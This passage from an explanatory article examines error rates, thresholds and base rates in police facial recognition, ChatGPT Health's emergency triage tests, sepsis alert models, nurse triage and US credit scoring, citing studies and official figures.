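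Police chiefs therefore faced this compromise in 2024 partly because the police were using an inferior matcher. Cognitec told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that they were running version 5.5 of its software, which had since reached 5.9, and that the upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias.

The test produced no false matches in 3,914 searches, but the true false-match rate could still be as high as 0.08% (3/3,914, a standard approximation for a 95% upper limit). That rate would grow to about 8% in a database 100 times as large. The volunteers also included a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but their scores against each other were as high as those of true matches, and the laboratory left those comparisons out of its count of false matches. A threshold low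 enough to identify a suspect will probably also match the suspect's identical twin.

The Home Office planned to test the new software in police work in early 2026. In its *Summary* (2025) of the second test, it says it will choose the settings using the laboratory's results and other evidence, and can change them later. Even a good matcher can be less accurate for some groups than others at a bad threshold. At a threshold of 7,727, the new software would return no strangers, but it would miss 10% of the Black women present and 4% of the white men. The laboratory also found that group differences depend on the threshold in a live camera system. The differences were not statistically significant at two of the three settings it tested, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*.

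### ChatGPT Health and four emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 short case descriptions written by clinicians. Each had 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, for a total of 960 responses.

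The chatbot rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It recognized classic emergencies such as stroke, but it told patients who were close to respiratory failure or had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, if friends or family had played down the symptoms. Race and sex made no significant difference, although the study was too small to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

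The 52% is based on 64 emergency responses, of which the chatbot got 33 wrong. Each vignette had 16 versions, so the 64 responses must come from only four vignettes. These may cover even fewer distinct medical situations, because the 60 vignettes were 30 pairs, with one of each pair giving test results or measurements and the other relying on symptoms.

The 16 versions of each case are not independent. If a chatbot doesn't recognize ketoacidosis in a white man, it probably won't recognize it in a Black woman with the same symptoms. If all 64 responses were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share of emergencies under-triaged would run from about 40% to 63%. If each case counts only once and the chatbot under-triaged two of the four, the interval runs from 7% to 93%. So the study is good evidence that the chatbot sometimes gave dangerous advice, which may be reason enough to worry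 about a product with millions of users, but it is very weak evidence of how often the chatbot did so.

### Did the exam format cause the failures?

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that nobody uses a chatbot this way. The prompts required it to choose one of four lettered options using only the information in the message, and barred it from asking questions. A real patient would get an answer in ordinary language and could reply.

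The researchers wrote 17 scenarios, including the two emergencies that ChatGPT Health had mishandled, and gave them to five other models. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time with the exam instructions and 70.1% of the time with messages like those a patient might type. This improvement was modest, but the format made a much larger difference in one asthma emergency. The researchers gave each model the facts of that case 25 times in each format and counted how often it recommended emergency care.

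| Model | Lettered options | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For three of the models, then, the format alone could turn good advice into a recorded failure.

The results were less consistent when the team used the original study's exact prompts. GPT-5.2, which had done badly with lettered options in the table, recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of each emergency. Claude Opus 4.6, which had always been right in the table, recommended it in only 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of the ketoacidosis case. Removing the exam instructions helped some models and hurt others. If the format were the main cause of failure, we would expect the same models to fail in both experiments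 and to improve when it was removed.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in Australia. Two of the five language models they tested also judged the free-text answers. Their cautious conclusion that the 52% is not a stable estimate of how the product behaves in use seems right, though their title claims more. Even with natural messages, the models chose the wrong level of urgency about 30% of the time, and the researchers don't claim that real patients would get better advice.

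### Recovering a chatbot's cost ratio

When a model misses an emergency, it may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected a substantial risk and still advised the patient to wait. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish between these explanations using the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study.

1. They asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning any decision.
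2. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model what the patient should do.
3. After doing this for every case, they estimated the probability above which the model tended to refer patients.
4. They turned this threshold into a cost ratio by running the threshold formula backwards, so that a threshold of 20%, for example, gives a ratio of 4.

This analysis doesn't require looking inside the model. The researchers ran it on six models, each at three reasoning settings. The implied ratios varied widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning. A hospital that installs one of these models without specifying a ratio therefore accepts whatever ratio the model has.

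Yamin and colleagues measured how well the models recognized emergencies by comparing the models' stated probabilities with the doctors' judgements. The AUCs ranged from 0.95 to 0.99, but they rest on the same four emergency vignettes. Pairing these with the 32 non-emergency vignettes gives a model only 128 pairs to rank, so the AUCs are less impressive than they look. On a larger set of 40 emergency vignettes and 38 others, four of the models had AUCs from 0.88 to 0.94. This is stronger evidence of good ranking, although for 28 of the 40 the doctors were sure that the patient needed prompt attention but not that it had to be in an emergency department.

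The researchers then tried to change the models' decisions by telling each one, in plain language, how many times worse it was to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital needlessly, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. When GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, was told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

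This worked better for some models than for others. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely even with minimal reasoning, while GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to it when reasoning was off. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by too little, especially at extreme ratios.

Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, which affects what a recovered ratio means. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, but only 5% of them have an emergency. If it refers everyone above 20%, it appears to use a ratio of 4, but in practice it treats a missed emergency as 19 times as bad as a needless referral. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could have its doctors review a modest sample of local cases and choose the threshold that minimizes the weighted total of missed emergencies and needless referrals. This would compensate for poor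 calibration as long as the model ranked patients well and the relation between its estimates and real outcomes didn't change.

### How much of the harm came from the threshold?

In the police search, the same software returned a stranger in a third of searches for absent people at a threshold of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. But raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 meant missing about 8% of the people who were present, because the software separated the right people from strangers poorly. The second matcher separated them completely on the same faces, so with good photographs police needn't have chosen between returning strangers and missing people who were present. With bad photographs they might still have to, whichever software they use.

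ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and needlessly referred about 10% of other patients. The general-purpose models from other families caught 94% to 100% and needlessly referred 12% to 28%. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a difference in thresholds, but that can't be the whole explanation. A lower threshold normally brings more false alarms, and the safety instruction brought GPT-5-mini no more. Judging by GPT-5-mini's probability estimates, ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than it should have at its false-alarm rate, possibly because it didn't apply any single threshold consistently. Nobody can check this, because the version in the original study is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions.

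Whether the other models did better than ChatGPT Health depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. A model with the worst figures in both ranges would catch 94% of emergencies and needlessly refer 28% of other patients. On the 576 cases in the main analysis, it would catch about 29 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health and make about 92 more needless referrals. It would be better if a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as a needless referral, as most doctors presumably think.

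The threshold is easy to fix in both cases, by changing a setting or adding a sentence to a prompt. A new threshold won't make a police force's matcher rank faces better, but the force can replace the matcher. The cases differ in who would object to changing the threshold. Patients would probably welcome a chatbot that sent them to hospital more readily, up to a point. Detectives objected when a higher threshold gave them fewer leads, and the people whose photographs the lower threshold returned had no say in the decision.

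### What tests with known answers leave out

The face test could be scored unusually reliably because the laboratory knew who was in every volunteer's photograph. The triage test was scored against doctors' opinions about invented patients. The doctors weren't sure whether 24 of the 60 vignettes called for an emergency department, and the main analysis left those out. Not marking a chatbot wrong where doctors are unsure is reasonable, but these may be the cases in which patients most need good advice.

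Both tests also used unusually clean inputs. The volunteers' faces were large, in focus and fully visible, though some wore sunglasses or hats. Police inspectors found officers searching with blurred images and images containing several faces. The National Physical Laboratory notes that scores change with image quality and that users may need to adjust the threshold. The vignettes gave exact durations and orderly medical histories, but a frightened patient may leave out the most important symptom.

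Both tests measured only the system's first answer. The laboratory tested the face matcher without the officers who review its candidates, so the false positive rates don't measure how often police wrongly suspect someone. The patients in the ChatGPT Health test were vignettes, so they couldn't answer questions or ignore the advice. Nurses also miss emergencies, but the test didn't have a nurse assess the same vignettes for comparison.

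The testers also chose the base rates. In the face test, 47% of the searches were for someone in the database. At that rate and a threshold of 0.7, three-quarters of the searches that returned anyone would include the right person, if we ignore the difference in database size. If only one police search in 20 were for someone in the database, only 14% would. In the triage test, 11% of the cases in the main analysis were emergencies. Among people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms, the share might be closer to 1%. At 1%, the model with the worst figures in both ranges would be preferable to ChatGPT Health only if a missed emergency were at least about 39 times as bad as a needless referral, compared with three times at 11%.

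## Records of systems in use: street cameras, sepsis warnings and nurse triage

No one chooses the base rate when a system is in use, and software that is almost always right in one place can be wrong every time in another.

### Two error rates from one year of street cameras

In live face recognition, police point a camera at a public place, and software compares every passing face with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. If a comparison scores above a set threshold, nearby officers get an alert and decide whether to stop the person. According to its annual report, London's Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces this way between September 2024 and September 2025 and had 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false.

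The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is the 10 false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 0.48%. Both figures are correct. The first means that someone walking past the camera has roughly a 1 in 315,000 chance of setting off a false alert, and the second means that an officer who receives an alert should expect about 1 in 208 to be wrong.

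London's predictive value of 99.5% is far better than the 9% in the earlier screening example, although the base rates are similar. About one face in 1,500 set off a correct alert in London, compared with one true case per 1,000 people in the example. The predictive values differ so much because the example's model wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, about 3,000 times the London rate.

It is easy to confuse the share of alerts that are wrong with the share of scanned faces that trigger a wrong alert. In its FAQ, the British Transport Police, which polices the railways, cites the London record as showing that about 1 in 230,000 "recognitions" was incorrect. The figure makes sense only if it counts every face scanned, because otherwise the Metropolitan Police would have needed 2.3 million alerts to make ten mistakes. Most readers, however, would take a recognition to be an alert.

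Official guidance also uses the per-face rate. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) suggests that false alerts should be at most 0.1% of the people who pass the camera. That limit would have allowed the Metropolitan Police about 3,100 false alerts in the year, alongside 2,067 correct ones, so three in five alerts would have been wrong.

A correct alert also doesn't mean that the person should be arrested. The cameras led to 962 arrests, or 46 for every 100 alerts. Watchlists include people who are free but under court-imposed conditions, such as registered sex offenders, and officers may stop them only to check that they are complying. In the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. So the 99.5% is the probability that a flagged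 person is on the watchlist, and whether officers have a good reason to stop him depends on why he was put on it.

### The same threshold with no correct alerts

The British Transport Police began a trial of live facial recognition in London railway stations in February 2026. By the end of July they had scanned more than 500,000 faces and had one alert, which was false (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*; Carter, 2026, *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*). Carter puts the cost of the 18 deployments at £320,786.

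The table compares this trial with three other records.

| | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts as a share of faces | False alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | about 4.65 million | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Western Australia Police, five months of 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 0.0007% | about 3% |
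| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

The second row adds up the deployments listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), where a few rows are inconsistent. The Australian force's figures are from Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). The 3% is an estimate that assumes each of the 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks came from a separate correct alert. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the Australian force calculated its error rate.

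The railway trial had the fewest false alerts per face in the table, but its predictive value was zero because its only alert was false. The matcher doesn't seem to have been at fault, since 500,000 faces would produce one or two false alerts at the Metropolitan Police's rate, and the railway police had one. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, they would also have had about 330 correct alerts, but they had none.

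*'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) quotes the force's explanation, which included a "deliberately high threshold". The threshold can't account for the difference between the two forces. The railway police set theirs at 0.64, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives 0.64 as its typical setting. Both forces also use NEC's NeoFace software.

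The watchlists are a more likely cause. The Metropolitan Police's 2026 lists held roughly 15,000 to 19,000 people. The railway police listed only people of interest to their own force and used only their own custody photographs. Officers at the stations arrested four people wanted by other forces, but the cameras played no part in those arrests because the railway police's watchlist did not cover such people.

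Location probably matters as well. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 470,000 faces, 173 arrests and one false alert. The railway trial scanned a similar number of faces and also had one false alert. More than 60% of the people arrested in the Croydon trial had committed their offences in Croydon, so police were looking for local offenders on local streets, whereas a railway terminus draws people from all over the country.

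With no correct alerts in 500,000 faces, we can be 95% confident that the rate of correct alerts is below about 1 in 167,000, less than a hundredth of the Metropolitan Police's rate. People on the watchlist may still have walked past without the cameras recognizing them. The College of Policing notes that a force can measure misses only by putting known people, such as its own officers, on a test watchlist and sending them through the crowd. If the station cameras recognized nine in ten listed people, two listed passengers would have had a 1% chance of both being missed. If the cameras recognized one in ten, because of the angle or the lighting, 20 listed passengers would have had a 12% chance of all being missed. The force would need a longer watchlist in the first case and better-placed cameras in the second.

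False alerts should rise roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist, as in a database search, but correct alerts rise only if the people added to it use the station. The British Transport Police announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* that the trial would continue until November 2026. Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, told Carter that the police have to show that each deployment is proportionate. A camera that never raised an alert would have a false alert rate of zero, so a very low rate can't by itself show that a deployment is proportionate.

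### Who decides that an alert was false

The police decide whether an alert counts as an error. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) defines an alert as false if the operator compares the two images and judges that they show different people. It is a "confirmed" false alert if officers stop the person and find that he is someone else. Officers arrested none of the ten people falsely flagged in London in 2024–25. They spoke to six, each for less than five minutes, and didn't stop the other four.

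If the operator thinks that the images match but officers lose the person in the crowd, nobody finds out who the person was. The Metropolitan Police's 2026 list counts these cases as "true alerts unconfirmed", and they make up about 50 of some 2,880 alerts. If all of them were errors, the false share would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%. The true figure is probably nearer 0.6%, since most confirmed alerts were correct. Even at 2.3%, the predictive value would be almost 98%, so police can't have misjudged a large number of false alerts as true in these cases.

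### What ten cases can show about race

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in 2024–25 were Black. According to the force's report, as quoted by the BBC, this was "based on a very small sample size" and any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". Chaggar called it disturbing.

Ten false alerts is a small sample. If each is an independent draw, eight out of ten involving Black people is consistent with a long-run share from 44% to 97%. Even 44% is high, but whether the result is significant depends on the comparison group. The natural choice is the people who walked past the cameras, and nobody recorded their ethnicity. The Greater London Authority's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year* (2025) found that most of the 180 deployments in 2024 were in areas with a larger Black population than the London average. The highest share among its examples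 was 40%, in Thornton Heath.

Suppose that 40% of the people passing every camera were Black, which is probably too high for London as a whole. If the system were equally likely to misidentify anyone, the chance of eight or more of ten false alerts falling on Black people would be about 1.2%, so the result is statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. It would stop being significant only if about half of the passers-by were Black. The force may have used another comparison, such as the make-up of all its alerts, but on this one its conclusion looks wrong.

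That doesn't show that the software is biased. Since false matches are usually between people of the same ethnicity, Black passers-by will get more false alerts if Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, even from software that is equally accurate for every group. The ethnic make-up of the watchlists would help to check this, but the Metropolitan Police said in reply to a freedom of information request in 2024 that it doesn't hold that information, because it deletes each list within 24 hours of the deployment. Several false alerts might also come from the same photograph, in which case they aren't independent.

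(Had the result not been significant, it would have been poor evidence of equal treatment. Suppose that 40% of passers-by are Black and the system falsely flags them at three times the rate of others. With only ten false alerts, a test at the 5% level would miss this bias about 70% of the time.)

The cause makes little difference to the people stopped. The force could learn more by recording the ethnicity of the people in each false match, keeping counts of each watchlist's make-up after deleting the names, and pooling the results over several years.

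### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have a harder time with false alerts than street camera operators do, because checking a patient's identity can't show whether they have sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delayed treatment can be fatal. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model from the medical records company Epic that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis.

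Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709 (a sensitivity of 33%), and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (its positive predictive value).

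Doctors would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one who had sepsis at some point in the stay. If they rechecked a patient every time the score was high, they would have needed 109 checks to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours. Many correct flags were also of little use because doctors had already acted. Only 183 of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, which is one in every 38 patients flagged.

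By the threshold formula, checking the patients the model flags is better than checking nobody only if missing a case is more than about 7 times as bad as a needless check. If missing a case is more than about 17 times as bad, checking every patient is better than checking only those flagged. Many doctors would put the ratio above 17, because a brief look at a chart is a small burden compared with the harm of an untreated case of sepsis. But staff who get too many alerts start to ignore them, so each needless check does more harm as the number of checks rises.

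A later study at the same hospital found that the model may have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected infection. Kamran, Tjandra and Wiens (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to roughly chance when they used only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model that learns from these orders can look accurate without providing new information.

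These results are for an old version of the model. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled it and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

### When a weak predictor still helps

Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) measured whether alerts help patients, which neither Michigan study did. Their randomized trial included about 600 patients whom the original Epic model had flagged in a Cleveland emergency department. For half of them, doctors and pharmacists saw the warning. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other half, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the following month. So a model with poor accuracy on the wards in Michigan did some good in an emergency department where a pharmacist followed up its warnings.

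In the largest trial of a comparable system, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2025), Arabi and colleagues tested a much simpler alert based on three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. The trial covered 60,055 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The wards switched the alert on in a random order, and until then the computer generated alerts but showed them to no one. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower when staff could see the alerts.

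Hiding the alerts from doctors at first lets a hospital see what happens to flagged patients under ordinary care. Once doctors can see the alerts, their responses can bias the measured accuracy. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of those cases, the hospital will record 20 cases, and the predictive value will appear to be 20% instead of 40%. The more cases doctors prevent, the lower the predictive value will appear. Alerts can also make it appear too high, because they prompt doctors to order tests, which find mild cases that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

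A sepsis alert can prompt staff to treat the patient, which can change the outcome the hospital would use to judge whether the alert was right. Street cameras that match faces largely avoid this problem, since stopping a man doesn't change his identity.

### How often nurses get triage wrong

A triage model's error rate is hard to judge without the error rate of the nurses it would assist or replace. In most US emergency departments, a nurse gives each arriving patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax et al., 2023) compared these levels with the care patients later needed in 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals in northern California.

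Nurses chose the wrong triage level in 32.2% of visits. They over-triaged 28.9% of patients, treating them as more urgent than they were, and under-triaged 3.3%. The under-triage rate is low only because most visitors aren't critically ill. Among patients who turned out to need a life-saving intervention, nurses had put just 66% in the two most urgent levels, so they missed about a third of the sickest patients.

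The nurses made nearly nine over-triage errors for each under-triage error. That doesn't mean they consider under-triage nine times as bad, just as Blackstone's ratio doesn't mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

The study covered enough visits to detect differences that a sample of ten false alerts could not show. After adjustment, Black patients were about 18% more likely than white patients to be under-triaged. The under-triage rate was around 3%, so the difference amounts to about one extra under-triaged patient for every 200 Black patients, too few for any one hospital to notice from day to day.

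The nurses' 66% isn't comparable with the 48% of emergencies that ChatGPT Health caught, because Sax and colleagues counted real patients who needed a life-saving intervention, and the nurses could see them and take their blood pressure. A fair comparison would have a nurse and a model independently assess the same patients on arrival.

Hospitals have mostly tested models as an aid to nurses. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., 2025) studied three US emergency departments that began showing nurses a model's suggested triage level, which the nurses could accept or reject. Afterwards, nurses were better at identifying patients who became critically ill, and patients moved through the departments faster. These results are more relevant to a hospital than the model's accuracy alone because they reflect the decisions nurses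 actually made. But the study compared visits before and after the change, so differences in staffing or crowding could explain part of the improvement.

As with sepsis warnings, a nurse's triage decision can affect the records used to judge it. Patients marked as urgent get a bed, a doctor and a set of tests. If "urgent" partly means needing a lot of care, this treatment helps make the nurse's judgement look right. A patient marked as minor may give up waiting and go home. If he then dies there, or goes to a hospital that doesn't share its records, the first hospital will record him as a correctly triaged minor case. To find such patients, researchers have to link emergency visits to death registers and other hospitals' admissions.

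## Credit data: who bears the errors of a score that works for lenders

A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant almost never finds out, because the applicant has no loan to repay, whereas a hospital that wrongly sends a patient home may eventually hear about it. Researchers who want to know how often credit scores are wrong have had to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether refused applicants kept up with their other debts.

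### How a score becomes an interest rate

In the United States, lenders report their customers' payments to three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Companies such as FICO and VantageScore sell formulas that turn a person's credit file into a score from 300 to 850. The score ranks people by how likely they are to default, which usually means falling at least 90 days behind on any debt within about two years. Albanesi (2025), in *Credit Scores and Inequality Across the Life Cycle*, explains that US law generally keeps income, wealth and occupation out of the file and requires bureaus to remove most bad marks after seven years.

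A lender refuses applicants who score below a cut-off, which it can work out from its profit on a good loan and its loss on a bad one. It then sorts the rest into bands and charges applicants in the riskier bands more.

Suppose 100 people in one band each borrow $10,000 for a year, ten of them default, and the lender loses 40% of each bad loan. It loses $40,000 in total, so it has to charge each of the 90 who repay about $444 to break even. Now suppose 50 of the borrowers had a 5% risk of default and the other 50 had a 15% risk. The lender still breaks even, because its errors average out across the band. But with a score that could tell the two groups apart, it would need to charge the safer borrowers only about $211 each. Without one, they pay more than twice what their own risk justifies, and the riskier borrowers pay too little.

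A rival lender could win the safer borrowers by charging them less, but only if its score is better than the one other lenders buy.

(Errors don't always average out for lenders either. In the housing crisis of 2007 to 2009, mortgage delinquencies rose sharply among people with high scores, so many lenders had underestimated the risk at the same time.)

### Four people in ten in the wrong band

Scoring companies don't have to publish how well their scores perform, so Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, built a rival score. Using Experian files for a panel of one million households from 2004 to 2015, they trained a machine-learning model on the kinds of information a credit score may lawfully use. They always tested the model on data from two years after its training data. Its AUC was 0.91, against 0.86 for a widely used credit score.

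They then ranked everyone by each method and divided both rankings into the industry's five bands, keeping the bands the same size.

| Band according to the score | Share of people | Share the model puts in another band | Share who defaulted within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep subprime (300–499) | 6% | 55% | 68% |
| Subprime (500–600) | 20% | 47% | 44% |
| Near prime (601–660) | 14% | 70% | 22% |
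| Prime (661–780) | 36% | 34% | 6% |
| Superprime (781–850) | 24% | 26% | 1% |

Overall, the model put 41% of people in a different band. Albanesi and Vamossy call these people misclassified, but this means only that the score and their model gave different results. Any two rankings will differ on some people near the edge of a band, and in some bands nearly everyone is near an edge. Near prime covers only 14 percentiles, so someone in the middle of it leaves the band if their rank changes by eight percentiles in either direction. Superprime is wider and has only one edge. The difference between 70% and 26% therefore reflects the widths of the bands as well as the score.

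Later defaults are better evidence. The model would have moved 22% of people with subprime scores up to near prime, and 17% of this group defaulted, compared with 48% of those it left in subprime. The group also defaulted less often than people whose scores were already near prime. The score therefore overstated the risk of the group as a whole, but these rates can't show which members it was wrong about, since some did default.

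The credit score also rates some borrowers as safer than they are. The model would have moved 38% of near-prime borrowers down to subprime, and 35% of that group defaulted. These people could borrow on better terms than their risk warranted, which may not have helped those who then couldn't repay.

Being in the wrong band can matter a good deal. After adjusting for age and place, Albanesi and Vamossy found that 38% of people with subprime scores had a credit card, compared with 67% of those with near-prime scores. Among recent applicants for a card, 17% of those with subprime scores and 30% of those with near-prime scores got one. Someone who moved up a band might not gain this much, because the two groups differ in other ways and lenders would probably change their terms if they adopted a better score. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) counts 63 million American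 adults with subprime scores, so even a modest error rate in that band affects millions of people.

### Thin files

Credit scores are less accurate for some groups than for others. In Albanesi and Vamossy's data, the score had an AUC of 0.74 for people in the lowest fifth of incomes and 0.87 for everyone else. This means it ranks a defaulter above a non-defaulter about twice as often among low-income people as among everyone else.

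In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used TransUnion's records of 50 million people to test the VantageScore 3.0 credit score on mortgage applicants, including those who were refused. They counted an applicant as having defaulted if they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

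The contents of people's credit files were a more important cause of the gap than the use of a single formula that fits the majority and predicts poorly for everyone else. Training separate models for each group did little to close the gap, and neither did training models that gave the groups equal weight. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Such differences in credit files, including past defaults and whether someone had ever had a mortgage, accounted for about half of the gap. Much of the rest was among people who had never defaulted, perhaps because low-income and minority households have less stable incomes, which makes their first default harder to predict.

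In a thin credit file, one old late payment can be much of the evidence. Blattner points out in Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) that a single default from several years ago may be a poor guide to whether someone will default again.

A noisy score can hurt a good applicant even if it is right about her. Suppose a woman's record suggests a default risk of 4%, but the average for people with files like hers is 12%. A sensible lender will estimate her risk as somewhere in between. If the score is reliable enough to be given three-quarters of the weight, the estimate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 12%, or 6%. With the cut-off of 1 in 11 (about 9%) from the earlier lending example, she gets the loan. If it is reliable enough for only a quarter of the weight, the estimate is 10% and the lender refuses her, even though her record is the same.

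Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending on this principle to estimate what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone. The approval rate for minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase would come from people whom lenders now refuse but would accept if they knew their true risk. The estimated gain for low-income applicants is only 0.8 points, although the paper's summary suggests that disadvantaged groups in general would gain about as much as minority applicants. Better information would also reveal low-income applicants whom lenders now approve by mistake. The low-income estimate is also less reliable, because the natural experiment behind it was weaker for that group.

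### Is the problem the data or the formula?

Blattner and Nelson conclude that better prediction technology can't fix the noise, because the missing information isn't in the files. Albanesi and Vamossy disagree. Their model used similar files, and its predictions improved most for the people with the worst data. The AUC gap between low-income people and everyone else shrank from 0.13 to 0.05, and the gap between minority and other borrowers shrank from 0.06 to 0.03. Low-income people who did not later default rose about six percentiles in the ranking, equivalent to roughly 33 points on the credit score.

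The two results conflict less than they seem to. Blattner and Nelson's machine-learning models predicted only about as well as the commercial score, so their experiment couldn't show what a much better model would do. Albanesi and Vamossy had such a model, and it closed more than half of each gap. But their evidence is weakest for the people Blattner and Nelson studied. In the full sample, Albanesi and Vamossy classified people as minority if they lived in a mostly Black or Hispanic ZIP code. When they matched files to mortgage records that gave each borrower's race, minority borrowers fell by about one percentile relative to others under the new model. Running both teams' models on the same applicants would help settle the matter.

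Newer data complicates both accounts. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit files for over 25 million people to census and tax records that showed each person's race and parents' income. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people. By this test, the score is too generous to Black borrowers as a group. VantageScore's own study found no such difference, which Bakker and colleagues attribute mainly to VantageScore's use of ZIP codes to guess people's race.

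But they also find that gaps in scores remain among people who went on to repay equally well. A score can therefore overrate a group and still put its reliable members at a disadvantage. Blattner and Nelson's simulations suggest that noise is enough to explain the overrating. If a score is noisy, a person's true risk tends to lie between what the score indicates and the average for that person's group. Members of a group with more defaults will then default more often at any given score, even if the formula is not biased against other groups.

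If the law allowed it, lenders could correct the score for each group's default rate. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that scores that accounted for race were well calibrated for every racial group, but using them would have raised interest rates for Black borrowers. Of every 100 Black people with a score of 650, 39 kept up their payments, and a correction based on race would have made borrowing harder for those 39 too. The lender's predictions would become more accurate on average but less accurate for Black borrowers who would repay, whose risk they already overstated.

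### Mistakes in the file

Some credit files contain errors as well as gaps. The best-known measurement of these errors is a 2013 study by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. With expert help, 1,001 people reviewed their reports from all three bureaus and disputed anything that looked wrong. About 26% found an error that might matter to their score. The bureaus changed a report for 21%, the score changed for 13%, and about 5% moved into a risk tier that could get them a cheaper car loan. Only about one person in 250 saw a score change by more than 100 points.

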